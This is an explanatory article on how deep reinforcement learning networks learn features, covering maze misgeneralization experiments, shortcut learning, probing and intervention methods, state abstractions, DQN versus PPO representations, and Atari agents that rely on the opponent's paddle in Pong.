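# Learned features in deep reinforcement learning: why engineers cannot fully specify them and how to check them

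## Reinforcement learning and the features a network learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, change during training. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play video games, chess and Go, and they now use it to train language models. The network turns its raw input, such as screen pixels, into intermediate numbers called activations, and computes its actions from them. The activations make up the network's representation of its situation. A feature is one quantity that this representation encodes, such as the distance to a wall. Because features are produced by training and not written by engineers, finding out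 what they are takes separate work.

### A maze and its vocabulary

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 networks to find a coloured line in a maze on a 5 × 5 grid. The program that moves through the maze is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, and picks an action, a move in one of four directions. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the line. A trained agent needs about four steps to reach a goal, while one that moves at random needs about 96.

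The state is the full condition of the environment, and an observation may show only part of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that is inside a maze and sees only what is ahead. An image of a door could match many places in the maze, each of which may require a different move, so the agent has to remember some of what came before.

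Since rewards can arrive late, an agent needs some way to judge a situation before the reward comes. The usual yardstick is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with each one shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the line is worth 10 and γ is 0.99. Reaching it on the fourth move gives a return of 10 × 0.99³, or about 9.7, while reaching it on the 96th gives about 3.8. A value function estimates the return to expect from a situation. Some agents estimate a separate value for each available action, and their policy can simply be to take the action with the highest estimate.

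### How a score changes a feature

In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) describe a network with two parts. An encoder maps observations to a list of numbers x, and a smaller network then maps x to an action or a value. The features are in the encoder.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known early example, an Atari player built at DeepMind. Its input was the last four screen frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Two layers of small image filters and a layer of 256 units turned those 28,224 numbers into 256. A final layer then computed a value for each joystick action as a weighted sum of the 256. Unlike earlier Atari programs, this one used no hand-written visual features. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) uses "end-to-end" to mean that the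 network learns joystick actions directly from raw pixels, with no hand-crafted features in between.

Training works on one number, the error in a value estimate. Say the agent fires, the score goes up by 1, and the network had estimated the value of firing at 0.2. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen:

y = r + γ · max Q(next screen, action)

Here Q stands for the network's own value estimates. If the game ends with that shot, there is no next screen to count, so the target is 1 and the error is 0.8. Gradient descent then changes each weight in the network in proportion to the error multiplied by how much the estimate would change if that weight changed. For a weight in the final layer, this second factor is the activation the weight multiplies, while for a weight in the encoder it also depends on the final layer's weights. The update pushes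 a unit's activation on this screen up if its weight towards "fire" is positive and down if that weight is negative.

Over millions of frames, training adjusts the units in whatever way helps to reduce such errors. The calculation contains no reference to a ship or a ball, and nobody tells the network that either exists. Mnih and colleagues wrote cautiously that end-to-end training "may learn features that are directly relevant" to telling action values apart.

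The agent also influences its own training data. Mnih and colleagues point out that if the agent estimates that moving left is best, most of its new experience will come from the left-hand side of the screen. The training distribution, the range of situations an agent meets while it learns, therefore depends partly on what the agent has already learned. Engineers who choose the game do not control exactly which parts of it the network will practise on.

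### What engineers fix and what they leave open

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." More precisely, engineers choose the inputs, the architecture, the reward, any other training losses and the environments, and these choices constrain the features a network learns but do not determine them.

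Engineers can constrain the features a network learns, and some of these constraints are absolute. Mnih and colleagues converted the Atari frames to grey before giving them to the network, so none of its features could distinguish two colours that convert to the same grey. They also set every positive reward to 1, which removed the direct pressure to distinguish large rewards from small ones. An engineer who wants the network to represent a particular quantity can add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective such as predicting the agent's position. This makes the network much more likely to represent that quantity, but it does not determine what else the network will represent or what it will rely on when it acts.

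Maze experiments give unusually direct evidence about which features an agent learns when the training design leaves more than one option open. In one experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background. A computer image has three colour channels, and pure yellow appears in the red and green channels but not in the blue, so an agent could detect the line by either red or green. The 100 runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the particular mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between a red line and a green line. Of the agents with a clear preference, roughly half headed for red and half for green.

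This evidence is behavioural, because the experimenters inferred the features from the agents' choices and did not examine the networks' internals. Colour channels also did not fully explain those choices. An agent that detects its goal through the green channel should choose a yellow gem over a red line, because yellow contains green. But agents' choices between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Many agents had no strong preference between red and green, which suggests that they used both channels. In another batch of 512 agents, trained on a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It differed from the others only in its random seed.

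Engineers can predict some of a network's features in advance. The blue channel, for example, could be ruled out from the start. Barez and colleagues also report that similar features and computational patterns recur in models that different teams trained separately. They find weaker support for the stronger idea that whole representations converge on one form, and the similarity measures behind that idea have proved fragile. An engineer can often make a good guess about what a network will learn, but still needs to check that guess on the trained network.

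### An estimate that is right for the wrong reason

A calculation small enough to do by hand shows how this happens. Take a value estimate with two inputs and no hidden layers:

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ indicate that a maze's exit is near, and let x₂ measure the glow of a lamp beside it. In training the two always occur together, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the correct value is 1. Both weights start at zero.

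At each step, gradient descent adds to each weight an amount proportional to the error times that weight's input. The lamp's input is three times the exit's, so its weight grows three times as fast. With a step size of 0.05, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1 as w₁ approaches 0.1 and w₂ approaches 0.3. At those weights, the exit contributes 0.1 to the estimate and the lamp contributes 0.9.

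The training error is zero. If the lamp is removed, the estimate drops to 0.1, even though the exit is just as near. If the lamp is hung in a dead end, the estimate there is 0.9. The lamp is a proxy feature, meaning that it accompanies what matters in training but may not do so elsewhere. Further training on the same data would not help, because there is no error left to correct.

Any pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits the training data equally well, including (1, 0), which ignores the lamp. Gradient descent stops at the pair nearest its starting point. If w₁ starts at 0.5 instead of zero, training ends at 0.55 and 0.15, and the exit carries 55% of the estimate. Only the initial weights differ, much as between two seeds in the coloured-line experiment. The scale of the inputs also affects the result. If the lamp's signal were 1 and both weights started at zero, each input would carry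 half of the estimate.

In real data, two quantities seldom coincide every time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this milder case in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They separate a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In their synthetic data, one feature was right 90% of the time, and a rival was less reliable but amplified. Linear models like the one above were relatively unbiased, but networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer relied on the amplified feature more than the best possible classifier would. On pictures of a circle and a square, a standard image network also relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive.

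Linear models can still learn shortcuts, though. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a linear task in which gradient training favoured a shortcut although a perfectly reliable feature was available. These results all come from classification, where each example comes with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour can make the problem worse, because an agent that always heads for the lamp will seldom come across an exit without one.

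### Three questions about a representation

Zero training error did not show that the estimate captured what matters. A better test is to check whether the quantity is present in the activations, whether the agent uses it, and whether it still guides behaviour correctly when correlations from training no longer hold.

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long distinguished between information being present in a system and the system using it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that an internal state can hold highly relevant, easily read information and still have no effect on what the system does. Which information is relevant depends on the task. A rat looking for food in a maze doesn't need to know the texture of the walls, but the texture may matter a lot if the rat wants to climb out.

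The last question goes beyond both. In the lamp example, the exit is one of the two inputs and the estimate uses it, though it contributes only a tenth of the total, and the estimate still fails once the lamp moves. Some philosophers add a related condition, that a pattern of activity represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that this belongs in the definition. For someone deciding whether to trust an agent, the definition matters less than whether the errors occur, and in what circumstances.

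Probes test whether a network's activations contain information about a chosen concept. A probe is a small model, often linear, that learns to predict the concept from the activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. For example, a researcher could record the activations for several thousand maze pictures, label each picture by whether the goal lies to the left, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how researchers could decode which discs lay on which squares from the activity of a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

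Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses a feature. They change some activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Ablation replaces the activations with zeros or with their average. Patching replaces them with activations from a different input. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv. If v represents "the goal is to the left", adding it while the goal is on the right should make the agent turn the wrong way. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size, and checking that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Even an intervention that passes these checks shows only that the activations influence behaviour, not the whole mechanism behind it.

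Probes and interventions both need a concept to start from, and the network may rely on something nobody thought to name. A sparse autoencoder is a way of looking for candidates. It is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary D, so that h ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

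The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. For 256 activations, the dictionary might hold 2,048 directions, with perhaps a few dozen active on any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and try to label what they have in common. The label is a hypothesis to test by intervention. A dictionary trained from another seed may not contain the same direction.

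Testing whether behaviour survives a broken correlation depends more on the environment than on any tool. Somebody has to build a situation in which the proxy and what it stands for no longer occur together, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did when they put a red line and a green line in the same maze.

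## One maze, two learning algorithms, two representations

Engineers choose the learning algorithm, which turns experience into weight changes. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, tested how much this choice affects what a network represents. They used different learning algorithms to train two networks to solve the same maze from overhead pictures. Each network had two layers of image filters followed by two layers of 128 units, and their architectures differed only in the output layers. Both networks learned to reach the goal, but their internal activations grouped the maze's locations differently.

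The maze copies a labyrinth that neuroscientists built to study navigation in mice. It branches repeatedly, with six two-way choices on the route to the goal. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. An attempt ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

### Learning values or learning a policy

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides methods into those that learn action values and pick the action with the highest one, and those that adjust the policy directly. Halvagal and colleagues used one method of each type.

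The first network learned with DQN (deep Q-network), the value-learning method of DeepMind's Atari player. The agent sometimes takes a random action instead of the one with the highest estimated value, to keep exploring. After each step it stores the picture, the action, the reward and the next picture in a memory that holds 50,000 steps. The algorithm then draws 64 stored steps at random and corrects their value estimates, as in the Atari example. Many of the stored steps come from earlier versions of the policy.

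The second network learned with PPO, or proximal policy optimisation. It has two sets of outputs: an actor, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current situation. The agent first plays for a while with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm then estimates an advantage A, roughly how much better things went than the critic had predicted. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others. To keep any one update small, PPO maximises

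min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Halvagal and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If "left" had a probability of 0.25 and turned out well, the objective rewards raising it to 0.30 and offers nothing for going further. After a few passes over this experience, the algorithm discards it and the agent plays again with the new policy.

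Because rewards shrink with delay, DQN's outputs have to reflect how far away the goal is, while the outputs of PPO's actor only have to indicate which way to go. The output of PPO's critic also has to reflect distance, and in this experiment the critic shared all the hidden layers with the actor.

### When two situations count as the same

A state abstraction is a rule that treats different situations as the same when they match in a specified way. Researchers define these rules on a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, the rewards and the discount factor.

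Bisimulation is one of the strictest of these rules. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Writing P(C | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s into a group C of bisimilar states, the conditions are

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

for every action and every group. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) illustrates this with a room full of dirty dishes. For the task of washing up, a bisimulation can ignore the wallpaper and keep only where the dishes are and how dirty they are.

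Bisimulation compares each action only with itself, so it misses some obvious equivalences. Halvagal and colleagues show this on a 2 × 2 grid. The goal s₄ is in the corner opposite s₁, with s₂ directly below the goal and s₃ directly to its left. Going up from s₂ reaches the goal, but going up from s₃ runs into the wall, so the two squares are not bisimilar and all four states stay distinct. Yet the grid is symmetric about the diagonal from s₁ to s₄. If you swap s₂ with s₃, up with right, and down with left, every move has the same result as before.

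An MDP homomorphism captures this by letting actions change names along with states. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a general framework for reducing problems in this way. For a symmetry g, the conditions are

P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of going from s to s′ under action a. The grid now has three states: s₁, the pair {s₂, s₃}, and the goal. Its 16 action values fall into eight mirrored pairs, so an agent has half as many to learn. The solution carries back to the full grid, where "move to the goal" means up from s₂ and right from s₃.

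Policy symmetry is a much looser rule that treats two states as the same if the policy picks the same action in both. It separates s₂ from s₃, because the best move is up from s₂ and right from s₃. Both moves are equally good from s₁. If the policy goes up there, s₁ is grouped with s₂, even though s₁ is twice as far from the goal. A value function would group s₂ with s₃ instead, because with a discount factor of 0.9 both are worth 1, while s₁ is worth 0.9.

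### What each network grouped together

Halvagal and colleagues compared the networks using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They showed each network every state of the maze, recorded the activations in each layer and subtracted the average over all states. For each pair of states, they then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations. This is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If a network's representation follows a given abstraction, pairs that are equivalent under it should be more similar than pairs in general. The researchers knew which pairs were equivalent because they had worked out the homomorphism by hand on a simplified version of the maze.

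In the DQN network, states that were equivalent under the homomorphism had similar activations, while states that shared only a best action did not. The PPO network showed the reverse. Both patterns appeared before performance peaked.

The researchers measured how much the two groupings overlap, because a large overlap would make this contrast less meaningful. Only 2.4% of state pairs are equivalent under the homomorphism, while 30% share a best action. Of the homomorphism-equivalent pairs, 62% also share a best action, which accounts for a slight similarity among same-action pairs in the DQN network. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent under the homomorphism, far too few to produce PPO's pattern.

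It is less clear that DQN learned the maze's symmetry itself. Equivalent states have equal values, and Halvagal and colleagues attribute the DQN result to a good encoding of the value function, which happens to match the homomorphism in this maze. A network that represented little more than distance to the goal might pass the same test. Encoding distance would have helped PPO's critic too, but its value estimates were less accurate than DQN's, and the actor's training signal seems to have dominated the shared layers.

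DQN and PPO also differ in the data they learn from, since DQN reuses old experience and PPO does not. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the objective, the researchers trained a third kind of agent, Deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but only from its current policy's experience, like PPO. On a smaller maze with four choices, SARSA grouped states much as DQN did, which suggests that the objective is the main cause. The control is imperfect because the researchers gave SARSA an extra reward for getting closer to the goal, which changes the values it has to learn. The main comparison also used just one network of each kind. Newly trained DQN and PPO networks showed the same contrast on the smaller maze, but the random seed alone changed which colour an agent preferred in the coloured-line experiments, so more runs would make the result more convincing.

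### Poles, paddles and transfer

Outside the maze the contrast is weaker. In Cartpole, an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and in Pong it hits a ball with a paddle. Neither game has a practical exact reduction, so Halvagal and colleagues used mirror images as a stand-in for equivalent states. In Cartpole, both networks had similar activations for states that required the same push and opposed activations for states that required different ones. DQN therefore encoded the action too, but unlike PPO, it also represented mirrored states more similarly than random pairs. In Pong, mirrored states were only slightly more similar than random pairs under DQN and no more similar under PPO. The PPO network grouped states by action only in its later layers.

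The researchers also tested whether these differences affect what an agent can reuse in a new game. They pretrained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another game for 20 million. With pretraining, DQN did better in four of six pairings, about the same in one and much worse in one. Pretraining on Space Invaders raised its average score on Breakout from 4.15 to 5.45 but lowered its score on Pong from 11.78 to 5.89. PPO did worse with pretraining in five of the six pairings. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that Space Invaders hurt DQN on Pong because the two games are symmetric in different directions. But Breakout and Pong also differ in direction, and DQN gained slightly on each after pretraining on the other. Each condition had three runs, and several gains were smaller than the spread in scores, so this is weak evidence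 that the grouping itself helps transfer, and the researchers call it a correlation.

They also gave a text version of the maze to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, without training it on the task. States with the same best action had similar activations in all six prompt formats they tried. Structurally equivalent states had clearly similar activations only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, so this model's grouping of states depended partly on the prompt format.

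### Why engineers cannot write down the ideal abstraction

An engineer can write down an ideal abstraction for a small enough maze. When Halvagal and colleagues did this, a simple table-based algorithm learned the reduced maze faster than the full one. For most problems, however, finding the abstraction requires knowledge that the agent is meant to acquire through learning.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe five kinds of abstraction, ordered by how much they preserve:

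| What the abstraction preserves | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | The environment's dynamics and rewards |
| The value of each action under every policy | The values of all policies |
| The value of each action under the best policy | The solution |
| The best action and its value | The solution |
| The best action only | The best policy |

An engineer who already had the solution would have little reason to train an agent on that task. Walsh and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to reuse the abstraction on related tasks.

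The smallest abstraction is also not always adequate. Walsh and colleagues describe a toy world with four variables: horizontal position, vertical position, a colour and a counter. An abstraction needs both positions and the colour to preserve the value of every action, only the two positions to preserve the best action and its value, and only the horizontal position to preserve the best action alone. But an agent that plans in a related world using only horizontal position gets a worse policy. States that share a best action can have very different values, and merging them corrupts the value estimates that planning relies on. Value learning can fail for the same reason, although methods that search directly for a policy may still work. This is consistent with PPO solving the labyrinth with a representation organised around actions.

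Even with full knowledge of the dynamics, exact equivalence is fragile. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that it requires transition probabilities to match exactly, and probabilities estimated from data almost never do. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, add that in a world where no two situations are exactly alike, an exact rule finds nothing to merge. Researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with a distance:

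d(s, t) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here P(s, a) is the distribution of next states, and W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, between the next states of s and those of t over all ways of pairing them. The best achievable values of two states differ by at most d. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) note in *MICo* that the transition probabilities are usually unavailable and that the computation grows with about the fifth power of the number of states. A thousand states would take on the order of 10¹⁵ operations per action, and an Atari game has far more states than that.

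Trained networks do not reach this ideal by themselves either. *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations* (Albers, Suau de Castro and Oliehoek, 2021) compared agents' representations with one in which distances were proportional to d. None matched it exactly, and how close an agent came depended on the size of its network and on how the input encoded the state.

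Engineers can still specify some equivalences. For example, if they know that a game is mirror-symmetric, they can build that symmetry into the network's architecture. But they usually cannot list every equivalence that matters.

### A target that moves

The features a network needs also change as it learns, because a value function estimates the expected return under a particular policy. Suppose a maze has a shortcut that the agent walks past at first. The square at the shortcut's entrance is then worth no more than its neighbours, and the network can represent them the same way. Once the agent starts to use the shortcut, that square is worth more and the network has to distinguish it.

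*The Value-Improvement Path* (Dabney, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studied this sequence of value functions, each at least as good as the last, which leads towards the best one. It argued that a network can overfit to its current place in the sequence. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) had described the extreme case, a representation whose only feature is the current value. This representation predicts that value perfectly but may be useless once the policy changes.

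Dabney and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games and saved each network every 2 million frames. They then tested how well each saved network's features could fit the value functions from earlier and later in training by training only a new linear output. Agents whose features fitted future value functions better tended to score higher in the long run. Adding an auxiliary loss that also made the network predict the values of its past policies roughly doubled the mean and median scores.

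In methods such as PPO, the actor and the critic also need different information from the same layers. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) explains why with the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and earns a reward for each correct decision to accept or reject a part. The actor's choice should depend only on whether the current part is faulty. If the agent always chooses correctly, the critic's prediction depends only on how many parts are left, because the agent earns the reward whether or not a part is faulty. The smallest representation that lets this critic predict perfectly is therefore useless for choosing an action.

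Garcin and colleagues then gave the actor and critic separate networks and trained them on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Compared with a shared network's representation, the actor's carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. The critic's carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, while the actor's carried 20% less. Separate networks also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters.

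However, the separate actor's representation carried 37% more information about value than the shared one, even though it wasn't trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data. The critic's estimates influence which actions PPO reinforces, and the resulting policy visited situations whose observations contained more information about value. The actor extracted about the same fraction of this larger amount as the shared representation had of the smaller one.

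### Adding a loss for what should be represented

Whether an auxiliary loss helps depends on the agent. Castro and colleagues devised MICo, a distance related to d that takes less computation and that an agent can learn from its own experience. Training networks so that distances between their activations matched MICo improved a range of value-learning agents on Atari. When Garcin and colleagues applied the same loss to the actor in PPO and two related methods, it increased the information in the actor's features about value and level identity, reduced the information about actions, and generally lowered performance.

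Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, give a clear example of a loss that determined whether a particular quantity was detectable at all. They built ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 × 96 squares in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, so it needs memory to find its way back to places it has left. It learned with PPO and had a recurrent network, which carries 512 activations forward from one step to the next. The researchers also trained it to predict its position relative to where it started:

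total loss = PPO loss + 0.025 × ‖predicted position − true position‖²

They then trained linear probes to read the agent's position from the 512 activations. The probes beat chance for the agent's present position and for its positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and future. When the researchers trained new agents without the position loss, the probes did no better than chance. The new agents moved in much the same way and performed as well as the earlier ones in small arenas, but they did worse in large arenas.

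The probes' success with the loss is not very surprising, since the loss trains the network to make position easy to read from those same activations. Their failure without it is more informative. The survival reward alone did not produce a representation of position that a linear probe could find, even though position would seem an obvious thing for a foraging agent to track. The network might still have held some positional information in a nonlinear form. The drop in large arenas suggests that the agents with the loss used what they had learned about position, but the researchers compared separately trained agents and did not alter the position information inside a working one.

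## Atari: hand-written features, learned features and a Pong player that watches its opponent

Before DQN, researchers wrote features for Atari games by hand. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) published several sets of them with *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the software that lets learning programs play the games. They meant each set to work for any game. The simplest, called Basic, divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and has one yes-or-no feature for each combination of a tile and one of the console's 128 colours, or 28,672 in all. A feature is on if its colour appears anywhere in its tile. Another set, DISCO, was designed to detect objects and record their positions and velocities. A linear learner gave each feature a weight, which was all that training changed, and estimated values by adding up the weights of the features that were on.

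These agents played badly. In the 2013 DQN paper by Mnih and colleagues, DQN outscored the best of the hand-written feature sets on all seven games tested. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the agent with hand-written features scored 5.2 and DQN scored 168. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agent with hand-written features scored −19 and DQN scored 20.

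### Writing down what DQN had found

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Liang, Machado and colleagues asked which properties of DQN's network explained its success and tried to build those properties into a fixed set of features.

DQN's image filters apply the same weights everywhere on the screen, so they can detect an arrangement of shapes wherever it occurs. To imitate this, the researchers started from the Basic features and added features for pairs of colours at a given distance from each other. One such feature is on whenever a green pixel and a white pixel are two tiles apart horizontally and three vertically, anywhere on the screen. In Pong, the player's paddle is green and the ball is white, so this feature indicates where the ball is relative to the paddle.

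DQN also receives four frames at once and can detect movement, so Liang and colleagues added pairs in which one colour comes from the current screen and the other from a few frames earlier. This brought the total to about 20 million features, most of which are never active in any given game. In the last version, Blob-PROST, they merged neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs, a crude form of object detection, and recorded their positions and offsets at a finer resolution. With these features, a linear learner was competitive with the 2015 version of DQN across 49 games, ahead on some and behind on others.

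This is a serious counterexample to the idea that engineers can't write good features for such a task. But Liang and colleagues designed Blob-PROST by studying a network that already worked. Researchers had thought of objects and velocities before DQN, and DISCO had used them with little success. DQN provided evidence about which structure was worth encoding. Atari is also an easy case for hand-written features, because it has a small fixed palette and its objects are mostly solid patches of one colour.

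Even in Blob-PROST, the engineers wrote only the set of possible relations, and training determined how much weight each one got. In Pong, these relations include the ball's offset from the player's paddle and the opponent's offset from the player's paddle, and nothing in the feature set favours the first over the second.

Hand-made inputs can also help a deep network. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on the game Frostbite. Along with each frame, they gave it eight masks, each an image marking where one kind of object is. In under 10 million steps, the agent passed the score that Rainbow's developers had reported after a much longer run of 200 million frames.

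### Early attempts to look inside

DQN's own features were harder to describe. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) made one of the first attempts in *Graying the Black Box*. They let trained networks play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, recorded the last hidden layer's activations in 120,000 game states, and used t-SNE to place the states on a flat map, with similar activations close together. Then they looked at the game screens from each region of the map. States clustered by stage of play. In Breakout, for example, some clusters corresponded to digging a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball could bounce behind the wall.

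The maps showed that the network grouped situations in ways a person could recognise, but not which parts of the screen produced the grouping. A cluster of "tunnel" screens might depend on the gap in the wall, the ball's position, or something else that tends to be true late in a game. The researchers also chose the labels after looking at the maps.

Saliency maps address the question of location. A saliency map is a picture of the screen in which brightness shows how much each region affects the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) described a widely used way to make them in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They take a frame I, blur a small patch around the point (i, j), and run the network again on the altered frame

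I′ = I · (1 − M) + blur(I) · M

where M is a soft round mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The saliency of the point is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π is the list of the network's scores for the available actions, before it turns them into probabilities. If blurring the ball changes these scores a lot, the ball is bright on the map. If blurring a patch of empty background changes nothing, the patch stays dark. Repeating this across the screen gives the whole map, and using the value estimate in place of π gives a second one for the critic.

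Maps like these can reveal some kinds of cheating. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent on frames that contained a few extra pixels encoding an expert's choice of action. The agent's saliency was concentrated on those pixels. This case was easy to spot because nobody would expect a good player to look there.

Using a saliency map to explain why an agent does something sensible is riskier. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested such explanations in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using versions of Atari games whose contents they could edit. Researchers had noticed that a Breakout agent's saliency was often high around a tunnel in the bricks, and concluded that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. If that were right, the area of high saliency should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall to put the tunnel on the other side, the area of high saliency mostly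 did not follow it. The agent's output had been sensitive to that part of the screen, but the experiment did not support the tunnel explanation, even though it sounded natural to a human player.

### The opponent's paddle

Pong provides a clear example of a misleading saliency map. The player moves a paddle up and down on the right of the screen to return a ball, and the computer controls a paddle on the left. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents that play almost perfectly can wrongly depend on the computer's paddle.

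The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in nearly the right place by looking at the opponent. The opponent's paddle may even be easier to look at than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen. In the terms Hermann and colleagues use to describe shortcuts, the opponent's paddle is slightly less predictive than the ball but may be more available.

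Saliency maps did not reveal this. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player that tracks the ball and tries to send it past the opponent. A player that uses the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is would produce the same maps, because saliency maps show what the output is sensitive to, and both players would be sensitive to that paddle.

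So the researchers changed the game, much as others had moved the coin in the platform game CoinRun. They used HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games that several of them had helped build. In one version of Pong, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In another, called Lazy Enemy, it stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. Both versions are at least as easy for a person as the original. With the opponent hidden, the scores of agents that had been winning fell to the level of random play (about −20.7), even though the ball was still visible.

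Hiding the opponent is a slightly imprecise test, because it also gives the network a kind of picture it has never seen. Lazy Enemy is more precise because every object is on the screen and looks normal, and only the connection between the opponent's position and the ball's is missing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested a pixel-based PPO agent on this version, and the agent's average score dropped from 21 to −4.38.

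It's tempting to conclude that the agents ignore the ball, but the scores don't require that. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at a mixture of the two heights,

target = w · (opponent's height) + (1 − w) · (ball's height)

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle and the ball are at almost the same height, so every value of w works, as with the weights on the lamp and the exit. If the opponent instead stops 40 pixels away from the ball's height, the agent's aim is off by 40w pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it misses when the error is more than about 8 pixels, which happens when w exceeds about 0.2. Even an agent that relies on the ball for three quarters of its aim (w = 0.25) would miss. The collapse in performance therefore shows that the agents depend on the opponent enough to fail, but it doesn't show how much they also use the ball.

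### Removing an input by name

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut while working on a different kind of agent whose reasoning people can read. It uses a concept bottleneck, a stage in the network through which all information must pass as named quantities. An ordinary bottleneck model maps an image to a list of concepts, such as colours and positions, and then computes its answer from that list alone.

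Their agents, called SCoBots, have two such stages. First, an extractor turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as type, position and size. Then a fixed set of functions computes relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and quantities such as the speed of one. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these values. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, which a person can follow step by step. In the tree for Skiing, for example, one branch steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away.

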